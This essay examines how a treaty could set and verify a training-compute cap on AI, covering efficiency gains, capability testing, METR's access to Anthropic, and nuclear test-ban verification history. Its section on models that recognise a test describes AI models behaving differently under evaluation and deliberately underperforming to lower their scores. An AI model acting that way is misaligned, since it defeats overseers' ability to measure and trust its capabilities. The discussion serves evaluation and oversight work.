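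The formula also assumes that g stays constant, but AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI, which could raise g. In simulations by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, this made progress keep accelerating in 49% of cases, even with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers. The speed of efficiency gains mattered more than any other input. The share was zero among the fifth of cases with the slowest gains and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out any bottleneck in compute for training and experiments, which a treaty would restrict, so the risk under a cap may be lower.

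In simulations by Ho, Denain and colleagues, a detector caught a doubling in the pace of AI improvement within two or three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulated cases where nothing had changed. Applied to real data, it showed that progress had been nearly twice as fast since about April 2024. An alarm like this is a good reason to run more tests immediately, but it is weak evidence for lowering a worldwide limit right away.

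### What training compute leaves out

Even with a perfect value of g, an estimate would be wrong if it ignored other sources of ability. The clearest example is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so use much more compute each time someone runs them. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would. By that estimate, a reasoning model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform like an older kind of model trained with 10^25.

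Erben and colleagues leave run-time compute out of their threshold because the people who use a model decide how long it runs. That is defensible for a rule that only imposes duties on developers. A team advising on a ban should instead test each model with as much run-time compute as a determined user could afford, and report what the model can do with it.

Inspections offer some protection if the dangerous uses need large clusters, since inspectors would already be monitoring those, as Barnett points out. But he notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on just a few, so monitoring how people use models is much harder than monitoring training.

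Training after the main phase has also become more important. DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training to improve its reasoning, largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Based on the estimate of 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the whole model, post-training used about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Much smaller amounts can greatly improve a narrow skill. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues describe, a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a test of school mathematics after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. Small models still seem less flexible than large ones, but someone who wants help with a single dangerous task may not need that flexibility.

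Distillation causes a different problem, because a developer can train a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher, and so pass on abilities that took a lot of compute to create. Synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, can have the same effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves distilled models out of its estimate of g, since their abilities come largely from compute that isn't counted in their own training. This exclusion makes sense for studying algorithms, but a treaty's cap has to account for distilled models because distillation may be the way to build a dangerous model with the least compute.

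Models that can serve as teachers already exist, and a ban on new large training runs would not remove them. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of which anyone can download. The measurement team would therefore need a second ladder of student models trained with the best available teacher models, and should give officials the lower of the two compute figures.

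These estimates are harder to make because most leading companies don't publish how much compute they use or how they divide it between stages. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the estimates for models since 2024 uncertain. This is partly why the best public estimate of k depends on three families of Llama models. Researchers can place a new model on a scale of ability, but without knowing its training compute they can't tell how much of its lead over older models came from better methods. MIRI's drafts require reports on new runs, but those reports would not provide the missing figures for the larger models that companies trained earlier.

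### Counting more and testing directly

One response is to count more of the computation that goes into a model. Erben and colleagues would include any computation that updates the model's parameters or produces training material tailored to the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from it took about 10^11. Counting only the learning would have left out more than 99% of the computation.

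The rule handles distillation less well. When a student model learns from a finished teacher's detailed outputs, the rule would count the compute used to run the teacher but not the compute used to train it. It would also exclude compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, although the EU's AI Act includes it. A student could therefore gain much of the ability of a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP while its own count was only 10^24. Adding the teacher's whole training run would overcount, since a thousand students can share one teacher. I don't think any method of counting solves this, which is another reason to measure distilled models separately.

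A treaty could also limit post-training separately, as MIRI's drafts do for models that existed before the agreement. DeepSeek's post-training for R1 would have exceeded the drafts' cap about eightfold. But the mathematics example shows how much a far smaller effort can do, so the team would need to estimate a separate g for post-training and advise on that limit too.

The study for the Joint Research Centre recommends raising the EU's main threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the opposite direction from the treaty drafts, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The compute used in frontier training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to catch only the leading models has to rise too. If a ban is meant to keep a particular ability out of reach, its threshold has to fall as methods improve, because developers then need less compute to reach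 that ability. Both positions are consistent with the same evidence, but the two kinds of law have different purposes, so officials can't take a threshold from one and use it in the other.

A treaty could also add a trigger tied to what a model can do. The AI Act already lets regulators classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, even when its training compute is below the threshold. Erben and colleagues rely on this provision to answer the researcher Sara Hooker, who argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are unreliable because small models increasingly outperform larger ones. A similar trigger in a treaty could stop a training run that was within the cap but had begun to produce worrying results.

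The trigger would have to work during training. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, no state can prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy. MIRI's drafts include powers to pause an unfinished run and collect saved copies from it, which would make earlier testing possible. The team could also look for models that perform much better than their declared compute predicts, which Erben and colleagues suggest as a way to catch false reports. An unusually good score might mean that a developer had lied, distilled a larger model or found a better method. Either of the last two would change the team's estimate of C0.

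Lowering the cap stops working once unmonitored machines can supply the compute needed for a dangerous model. The 16 H100 chips that MIRI's drafts would let anyone keep could perform about 2.5 × 10^23 operations in a year at half their rated speed. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, those chips could produce an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today in a little over three years. If it falls by a factor of 10, they could do so in about nineteen months. Barnett therefore expects that governments would also have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months.

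## Can tests of AI models be trusted as evidence for a treaty?

Any estimate of what a given amount of compute can produce depends on test scores, which tend to understate what models can do. A model that passes a well-designed test of a dangerous skill has the skill, but a model that fails may still have it if the testers didn't draw it out. A treaty agency can therefore act with some confidence when a model passes, but it should treat a failure as only provisional evidence that the skill is absent.

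### Why a score is a minimum

A capability evaluation starts with tasks that have a checkable outcome, such as breaking into a practice network and copying a hidden file. Testers connect the model to tools (a command line, a web browser, software that lets it work through many steps), set a limit on time or spending, and run each task several times. A program, a human expert or another AI model then grades the attempts.

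Testers often compare AI models' scores with human performance to make the scores easier to interpret. METR, a nonprofit, rates software tasks by how long an expert would need to complete them. In METR's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a software engineer around five hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

A model can fail a test because of a badly worded prompt, a missing tool or a budget that ran out. People also keep finding better ways to use existing models, so the same model may perform much better next year with its parameters unchanged.

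In the school mathematics experiment that Erben and colleagues describe, extra training multiplied a small model's odds of success by 2.6. In the earlier hacking example, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds by four, and success reached 50% at about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If better elicitation multiplied those odds by 2.6 as well, it would have the same effect as almost five times as much compute, and the 50% point would fall to about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP. With one of the few methods equivalent to twenty times as much compute, it would fall to 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A team that had made little effort at elicitation would therefore have told officials that a ban at 10^24 FLOP was just low enough to keep success below 50%, when models well under that limit could reach it.

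The team can estimate this gap by retesting a model from two years ago with today's methods. If the model's odds of success have tripled, today's scores will probably rise by a similar amount, although a new kind of method could raise them further. The team also needs to be able to retrain the model, which outsiders who can only send it prompts usually can't do.

Test results also depend on chance. If a model fails all 40 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 7%, because a model with that rate would fail 40 times in a row about 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, testers would need about 300 attempts without a success, which is expensive if each attempt takes the model several hours.

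Tests also become less informative as models improve. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks that take people about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The length of task that the best models can handle had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so the interval covers about two years of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test suite contains few very long tasks and that the human times for those are often guesses.

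### Models that recognise a test

AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently from how they behave in ordinary use. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. According to PulseAugur, a news aggregator with machine-written summaries, METR judged the risk of sabotage to be low. But it was concerned that evaluation awareness might weaken Anthropic's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and that some bad behaviour could have escaped notice. This is a criticism of the test method and doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 was hiding anything.

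Alignment tests are especially vulnerable to models recognising that they are being tested, because these tests measure what a model chooses to do. A compute limit depends more on what a model can do, and recognising a test doesn't help a model break into a network. But a model could still fail on purpose, and its score would then be too low for a reason unrelated to the testers' skill.

Testers can defend against this by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, where it may mention that it seems to be in a test. They can also make the tasks look more like real work, or train the model on similar tasks, which makes it harder for the model to keep underperforming. None of these methods is reliable enough to prove that a model performed as well as it could. Examining a model's internal workings directly would be better, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification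 of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, judges current techniques inadequate for verifying those workings to another party.

Suppose a treaty allowed its members to raise the cap whenever the newest models near it showed no dangerous abilities. Weak elicitation, too few attempts and deliberate underperformance would all make models look safer than they were, so these errors would all push the cap up. A better rule would lower the cap quickly after a bad result, and after a clean result would only keep it where it was until the next round of tests. This rule would sometimes forbid harmless models. But waiting for certainty is risky too, because clear evidence may come too late to act on, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warns.

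### When national institutes tested together

Rival governments would want to run their own tests, and several have already practised testing together. In the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (since renamed), government testing bodies tested one model on two evaluation platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and compared their methods. Their first finding was that small differences in method can greatly affect the result. Testers can differ in how they word a prompt, how many attempts they allow or how they mark an ambiguous answer.

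Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a second exercise, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented in Paris in February 2025. It examined whether results change with the language of the test and how well AI models mark answers compared with people. The third, published in July 2025, tested agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

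The third exercise also measured how often agents handled risky tasks safely in different languages. The UK AI Security Institute reported an overall pass rate of about 40% in English, slightly higher than in other languages, though English did worse in some categories. The highest rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. Even the best combinations of model and risk reached only 60–70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise that tested conversation. The institutes caution that the two exercises used different models and topics and that the data were limited. Still, a government that tested only conversation could have reported an almost perfect record while another that tested agents reported frequent failures.

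These exercises mostly tested whether models behave safely, so they don't show how closely two institutes would agree about a dangerous ability. But even a modest disagreement could divide a treaty's members. Suppose an American institute finds that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP breaks into 40% of the test networks, and a Chinese institute finds 52%. On the curve in the earlier example, the American score puts the 50% point at about 2 × 10^24 FLOP and the Chinese score puts it at about 9 × 10^23. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would then be low enough by the American estimate but too high by the Chinese one.

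The institutes in the network had no stake in the answer. Under a treaty, each government might suspect the other of choosing methods to get the result it wanted. Institutes could reduce this suspicion by fixing the method before anyone sees the model, then exchanging full records of the attempts and rerunning each other's tests. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a smaller exercise of this kind with South Korea, on whether agents can do routine office work without leaking sensitive data. No two governments that distrust each other have yet held such an exercise on a model that either considers a military secret.

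### What METR could see inside Anthropic

Even with good methods, testers can't evaluate a model they can't access. Companies keep their strongest models private for months, and some never release them. The UK has one of the best-known testing institutes, but its access depends on the companies' goodwill. MPs point out in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see new models before release.

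Outside testers often have to rely on evidence from the company that made the model. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. It based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* describes an earlier study in which METR could test the internal models of OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic and read the models' reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could use.

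METR had much deeper access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and took no payment. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which covered the main stages of training, the compute used in each area, scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

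Even with this access, METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR worked from records and interviews and never asked to try the unreleased models itself. METR therefore assessed the company's measurements without repeating them.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including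 models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. With much less confidence, it attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

These figures matter to a treaty team because they affect the estimate of g, the yearly gain in efficiency. On the scale used by Ho, Denain and colleagues, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly 0.30 from better methods and 0.25 from growing compute. If total progress sped up 1.4 times while compute grew as before, methods would contribute about 0.52 units a year. Dividing that by Ho, Denain and colleagues' k of 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a g of about 22. A speed-up of 1.9 times would give a g of about 110.

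Those results are too rough to put before a council. They come from combining two different indexes, treating Anthropic's earlier progress as typical of the industry, and assuming a value of k that could easily be wrong. But they suggest that a team that planned around a g of 6 might need to review the cap much more often. A tenfold safety margin would last about 15 months with a g of 6, nine months with a g of 22, and six months with a g of 110.

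METR saw better evidence on this question but could not publish it. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could share its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing but can't check it.

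### Who gets to see the evidence

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is serious for a treaty meant to slow AI down. If the measurement team published the methods behind a high value of g, other developers could copy them, and the compute needed for dangerous abilities would fall everywhere.

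Secrecy also lets a company choose how to describe evidence close to a threshold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the unpublished version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

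A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI making progress about twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public version of the assessment that the threshold for dramatic acceleration had been passed, though she had not seen the unredacted version. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

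A British parliamentary committee has since asked to see what METR saw. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title, arguing that even when there is good reason not to publish something, a committee that will keep it confidential should still be able to see it. Byrne asked for the full text by 11 December.

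### Testing without giving away secrets

A treaty could give testers a legal right to the kind of access that METR had by invitation. Supervised work inside a company lets testers question the engineers and use the company's own tools, which is probably the best way to find out what a model can do. The company can still influence what they see, and testers who spend months there may come to depend on it. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. A legal right of entry would remove the risk of losing access but not the conflicts of interest created by job offers.

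Testers would have more independence at a secure site outside the company. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together. A team there could test a model for weeks, retrain it and let scientists from rival states watch. But the developer would have to hand over the model's parameters, and a thief who copied them would have the model permanently. The developer's best tools and most experienced staff might also stay at the company, which would make the test scores too low.

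With confidential computing, a feature of the newest chips, the developer and the testers would agree on a piece of code, then the developer would supply the model and the testers would supply the questions. The code would run where neither side could see the other's material, and both would learn only the final result. The Board doubts that this protection would withstand every attack a state could mount. The method also hides most of the information needed to judge a score. Testers who receive only "12%" can't read the failed attempts, so they don't know whether the model lacked the skill, misunderstood the prompt or recognised the test. The two sides could agree to release more, such as the model's written reasoning, but each addition would reveal more of what the developer wanted to protect.

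More advanced hardware might one day make it possible to prove how a company trained or ran a model without revealing the details. Among the expert estimates the Board cites, the most optimistic is that this would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that it is impossible. A treaty signed soon would have to work without such hardware.

Most member states would probably see only summaries, which are easy to produce and reveal little. Any mistake in the original report would also carry over into its summary. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and too coarse to support much of a conclusion. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because it had other evidence. A government that had read only the summary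 could not have found the error.

An agency could give different readers different amounts of detail. A few vetted scientists from several countries would see the full record and write their own opinion. The council would receive a confidential report with the scores and the range of error, and the public would get a short version. Each shorter version could include a list, like METR's, of the kinds of evidence the agency had left out and the conclusions that depended on them. Council members would then know when they were relying on the scientists' word, and could ask for more evidence before they voted.

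## What did nuclear test bans show about measuring a treaty limit?

No government has had to measure a compute limit yet, but scientists spent almost forty years on a similar problem for treaties restricting nuclear tests. Governments wanted to limit an explosion's yield, the energy it releases. Yield is measured in kilotons, each equal to the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15. When a country tested underground, outsiders could observe only the tremor. They expressed its strength as a seismic magnitude, on a scale where each whole unit means waves ten times as large. Magnitude was a proxy for yield, much as compute is a proxy for dangerous ability.

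### A worldwide system based on one explosion

In 1958 President Eisenhower wanted scientists to work out how to police a test ban before diplomats negotiated one. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that the question was political and experts couldn't settle it, but he agreed to the talks. The Conference of Experts ran in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. A single Western team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada met with delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania.

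Politics affected each side's choice of delegates. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the three American delegates were an opponent of a ban, a moderate supporter and a neutral chairman. The Soviet delegation included a high-ranking diplomat, while the US State Department sent only three junior observers. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) says the two sides differed because the Soviets thought the experts were preparing a treaty that would certainly follow, while the Americans thought the experts were finding out whether a treaty was feasible.

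The experts had little trouble with tests in the air and the sea. Underground tests were harder because small earthquakes produce similar signals, and the experts accepted only one way to tell the two apart. An explosion pushes rock outwards, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, while an earthquake should make it first move down at some stations. The method needed clear signals from at least five stations.

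The number of stations therefore depended on how small an explosion the system had to identify. American scientists calculated that identifying 90% of one-kiloton events would take about 650 stations. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110. Sir William Penney, who led the British, suggested 160 to 170, enough to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Both sides accepted his plan. Each year, between 20 and 100 events of that size would remain unidentified and need an inspection on the ground. The experts did not settle whether inspections would be automatic or whether the suspected country could veto them.

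They reported that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible. For underground tests, they had data from only one nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in 1957.

The experts could settle their disputes where they had more data. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes a dispute over how far away a listening post could hear an explosion in the air. The Soviets had calculated the distances from theory. Three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real tests overnight and found that the distances were much shorter. The Soviets then accepted the Western text with minor changes, but nobody could do a similar analysis for underground tests.

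Henry Kissinger, then an academic, complained in an article that the experts' finding had forced the United States into a critical policy decision when the country had fully explored only the technical side. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes the article as a rallying point for people who doubted that a complete ban was wise.

### How new tests undid the agreement

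In October 1958, just before the diplomats began their talks, the United States carried out a series of tests called Hardtack II, several of them underground. Senior American officials discussed the results on 30 December. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that the signals were only about 60% as strong as scientists had expected after Rainier, and that the first movement of the ground was harder to see. American seismologists concluded that what the experts had written about five-kiloton explosions was more accurate for 20-kiloton ones.

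Seismologists lowered their magnitude estimate for Rainier slightly, from 4.25 to 4.06, with a margin of error of 0.4 either way. The governments had opened negotiations on an estimate that a correction of about half the margin of error could overturn. If the experts had reported that the system would work down to somewhere between five and twenty kilotons, diplomats would have found the answer less convenient in August, but it might still have been valid after the winter.

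The president's science advisers handled the uncertainty better by showing officials what each choice involved. In a paper attached to the minutes, they wrote that no single threshold followed from the data, and that the right level depended on what the United States wanted from a treaty and how much risk it considered acceptable. A 20-kiloton threshold would carry little risk of secret violations but permit substantial weapons development. A one-kiloton threshold would permit much less development, but inspectors could check only a small fraction of the events just above it.

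The Soviets at first refused to consider the new data, and some American estimates were far too pessimistic. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress in 1959 that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, with 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s, seismologists had found that the number in those two countries was about zero.

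American theorists also suggested that a country could cheat by setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity, which they calculated might weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. An American panel thought a tenfold reduction was more realistic.

Scientists from both sides met again in late 1959 and disagreed entirely along national lines. They fitted different formulas to the same American tests, with M for magnitude and Y for yield in kilotons:

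American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The formulas agree at about 45 kilotons but differ for small explosions, which were the ones in dispute. A one-kiloton test has a magnitude of 3.65 in the American formula and 4.2 in the Soviet one. Because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, the two sides gave very different figures for how many earthquakes a year would be at least as strong as a one-kiloton test. The Americans calculated 25,000, and the Soviets eventually said 3,000. Part of the gap arose because the Soviets left out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves, while the Americans included every station.

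Barth found no reason in the records to think that either side's scientists were insincere. Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a ban, presented the theory of hidden tests himself. But the Soviet scientists had come to defend the 1958 report, while the Americans had instructions to update it. The formula that seismologists later adopted for Nevada gives a one-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two delegations' answers. Each delegation seems to have been wrong in the direction that fitted its government's position.

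### A limit written in magnitude

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, and in March the Soviet Union accepted that threshold. This proposal resembles a compute cap more than any other nuclear proposal does, because it limited a proxy, seismic magnitude, rather than explosive yield. Richards and Zavales give three formulas for converting the magnitude limit into yield.

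| Formula | Where it comes from | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| M = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y | American assumption in 1960 | 19 kilotons |
| M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | Nevada, published in 1981 | About 10 kilotons |
| M = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | Main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, published in 1992 | 2.5 kilotons |

A treaty that set the same seismic magnitude limit for both countries would have held Soviet tests in Kazakhstan to about a quarter of the yield it allowed in Nevada, but neither government knew this. The Americans had their first clear warning in December 1961, when Gnome, a three-kiloton test in New Mexico salt, produced stronger signals than a five-kiloton test in Nevada, although they had expected weaker ones. The United States dropped the magnitude threshold in 1962 because magnitude was so hard to determine.

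In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. More than 1,500 underground tests followed over the next three decades. Richards and Zavales estimate that the monitoring network proposed in 1958 would have worked about ten times better than the United States said was necessary. Researchers also found, too late for the talks, that they could identify explosions much more reliably by their surface waves, which are weaker than those of earthquakes of the same magnitude.

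Better seismology might not have saved the complete ban. Jacobson and Stein cite President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who blamed political and military conservatism on both sides for its failure. The Soviet government disliked inspections. Some influential Americans wanted to keep testing, and the pessimistic estimates gave them a respectable argument.

### The 150-kiloton limit

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited yield directly, to 150 kilotons for any underground weapons test. Officials rather than seismologists chose that number. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations abroad could easily have monitored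 any of the three limits. The highest was probably chosen because it interfered least with American weapons.

The limit took effect in 1976. To check a test, seismologists averaged its magnitude over many stations and used a formula of this kind:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias

Seismologists found A and B from tests of known yield, many of them in Nevada. The bias term corrects for the different rock beneath other test sites. Hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of the seismic waves' energy. The rock under Kazakhstan absorbs less, so the same explosion looks larger there.

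Suppose the Soviet Union sets off exactly 150 kilotons, the legal limit, in Kazakhstan. The formula for that site gives a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × log(150), or about 6.08. An American analyst who uses the uncorrected Nevada formula solves 3.92 + 0.81 × log(yield) = 6.08 and gets roughly 465 kilotons, three times the limit. The estimate depends heavily on the size of the correction.

| Bias correction | Estimated yield of the 150-kiloton test |
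|---|---|
| None | 465 kilotons |
| 0.1 | 350 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 265 kilotons |
| 0.3 | 200 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 150 kilotons |

Americans had known about the problem since the 1960s. In 1965 they set off an 80-kiloton test called Longshot in Alaska, and the Nevada formula put it at 300 kilotons. But they didn't know the right correction for Kazakhstan, so they couldn't be sure whether the Soviet Union was complying.

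In 1977 the Carter administration adopted a correction that made tests previously estimated at about 300 kilotons appear to be legal. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Soviets were breaking the treaty and that the administration had changed its calculations to avoid confronting them. The science supported the correction, but the suspicion was understandable because officials had changed the formula after seeing the results. The critics would have had a weaker case if both governments had agreed on the correction before the first test.

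The US government later described Soviet violations as "likely". Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, replied that such charges came from failing to account properly for the geology. Other seismologists used surface waves to calibrate the Soviet site and found that its seven largest tests up to 1982 had been close to the 150-kiloton limit. Even with the best correction, a few Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit, but van der Vink and Paine found that random error could explain the excess. If a country always tests exactly at a limit, random error will make about half of its tests appear to exceed it.

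The treaty required both countries, once they had ratified it, to exchange the yields of two past tests for each geologically distinct test area, so that each side could calibrate its measurements. But some US senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough, and the Senate didn't ratify. The data that might have reassured them therefore arrived only in June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect. Van der Vink and Paine, who favoured tighter limits on testing, think the doubts about measurement mostly hid a dispute over whether to restrict tests at all.

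In August and September 1988, the two countries held the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The visitors ran a cable into the ground near the bomb and recorded how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. This gave them a yield that didn't depend on how waves travelled through the Earth, which they could use to check the seismic estimates. A later seismic analysis gave a yield of 112 kilotons for the Soviet explosion and a bias of 0.35 between Kazakhstan and Nevada for tests of 100 to 150 kilotons. Correcting for that bias in the example above would give about 175 kilotons.

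Scientists also used newly available Soviet yields to test their methods on past explosions. NORSAR (1989), a Norwegian seismic observatory, found that the bias differed even between two parts of the same Soviet test site. After negotiators added new verification rules, the US Senate unanimously approved the treaty in September 1990. By then the treaty mattered less, because both countries had been free to test larger warheads before 1976 and their designers had learned to extrapolate from smaller tests.

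### Twenty years of rehearsals

While that argument went on, another group of seismologists, the Group of Scientific Experts, was preparing for a complete ban. In 1962, eight non-aligned and neutral countries had suggested that an international commission of scientists assess suspicious events and report to the treaty's members, who would decide how to respond. The plan stalled because it left unclear whether a country had to accept an inspection. But its division of work was sensible, and the Group later had an even narrower job than the proposed commission.

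The disarmament conference in Geneva set up the group in July 1976 to study how countries could cooperate to detect and identify seismic events. Governments appointed its members. The group's job was to design and test a monitoring system, while governments decided whether to ban tests. It held 45 formal sessions, the last in August 1996. Ola Dahlman of Sweden chaired it from 1983, and the Norwegian seismologist Frode Ringdal was its scientific secretary for all twenty years (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*).

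The group ran three worldwide trials, in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. Countries recorded seismic events, exchanged the data and compiled shared lists of the events. *GSETT 3* (1994) explains that the last trial was meant to test rapid data collection under realistic conditions. Negotiations on a complete ban had begun in January 1994, so scientists were running the trial while diplomats wrote the treaty. NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996) drew lessons from the trial for the monitoring network, which was still being negotiated.

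The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 50 main seismic stations and 120 supporting ones, about as many in total as Penney had suggested in 1958. Richards and Zavales expect the 50 main stations alone to detect more than experts in 1960 had hoped for from all 170. The treaty has not entered into force, but much of its network is running.

Government scientists had failed to agree in 1959, but this group adopted its third report unanimously in 1984, a tense year in the Cold War. Its members worked from trials they had planned together, so neither side could dismiss the data as the other's. It probably also helped that no treaty was close for most of those years, so a finding about seismographs didn't immediately strengthen or weaken anyone's negotiating position. AI scientists who waited until treaty negotiations began would lose that advantage.

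### Does the comparison with compute hold?

A treaty limit on compute would avoid some of the trouble governments had in measuring Soviet tests. The 1974 treaty limited yield, which foreign analysts had to infer from far away. A compute treaty would limit a proxy for dangerous abilities, and inspectors with access to the chips and records could count it fairly well. The two usual ways of counting compute agree much more closely than the Nevada and Kazakhstan formulas for estimating yield did. Governments would therefore have less reason to argue about whether a known training run broke the limit, and would argue more about whether the limit still prevented dangerous abilities.

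The magnitude threshold of 1960 shows why that argument could be just as bitter. The same seismic magnitude could mean different explosive yields in different rock. Similarly, a company with better algorithms or data can get more out of 10^24 FLOP than its rivals, so the same cap restricts it less. Judging a Chinese company's models by an estimate based on Meta's Llama models could be like using the Nevada formula in Kazakhstan. A measurement team would need calibration models from every leading developer.

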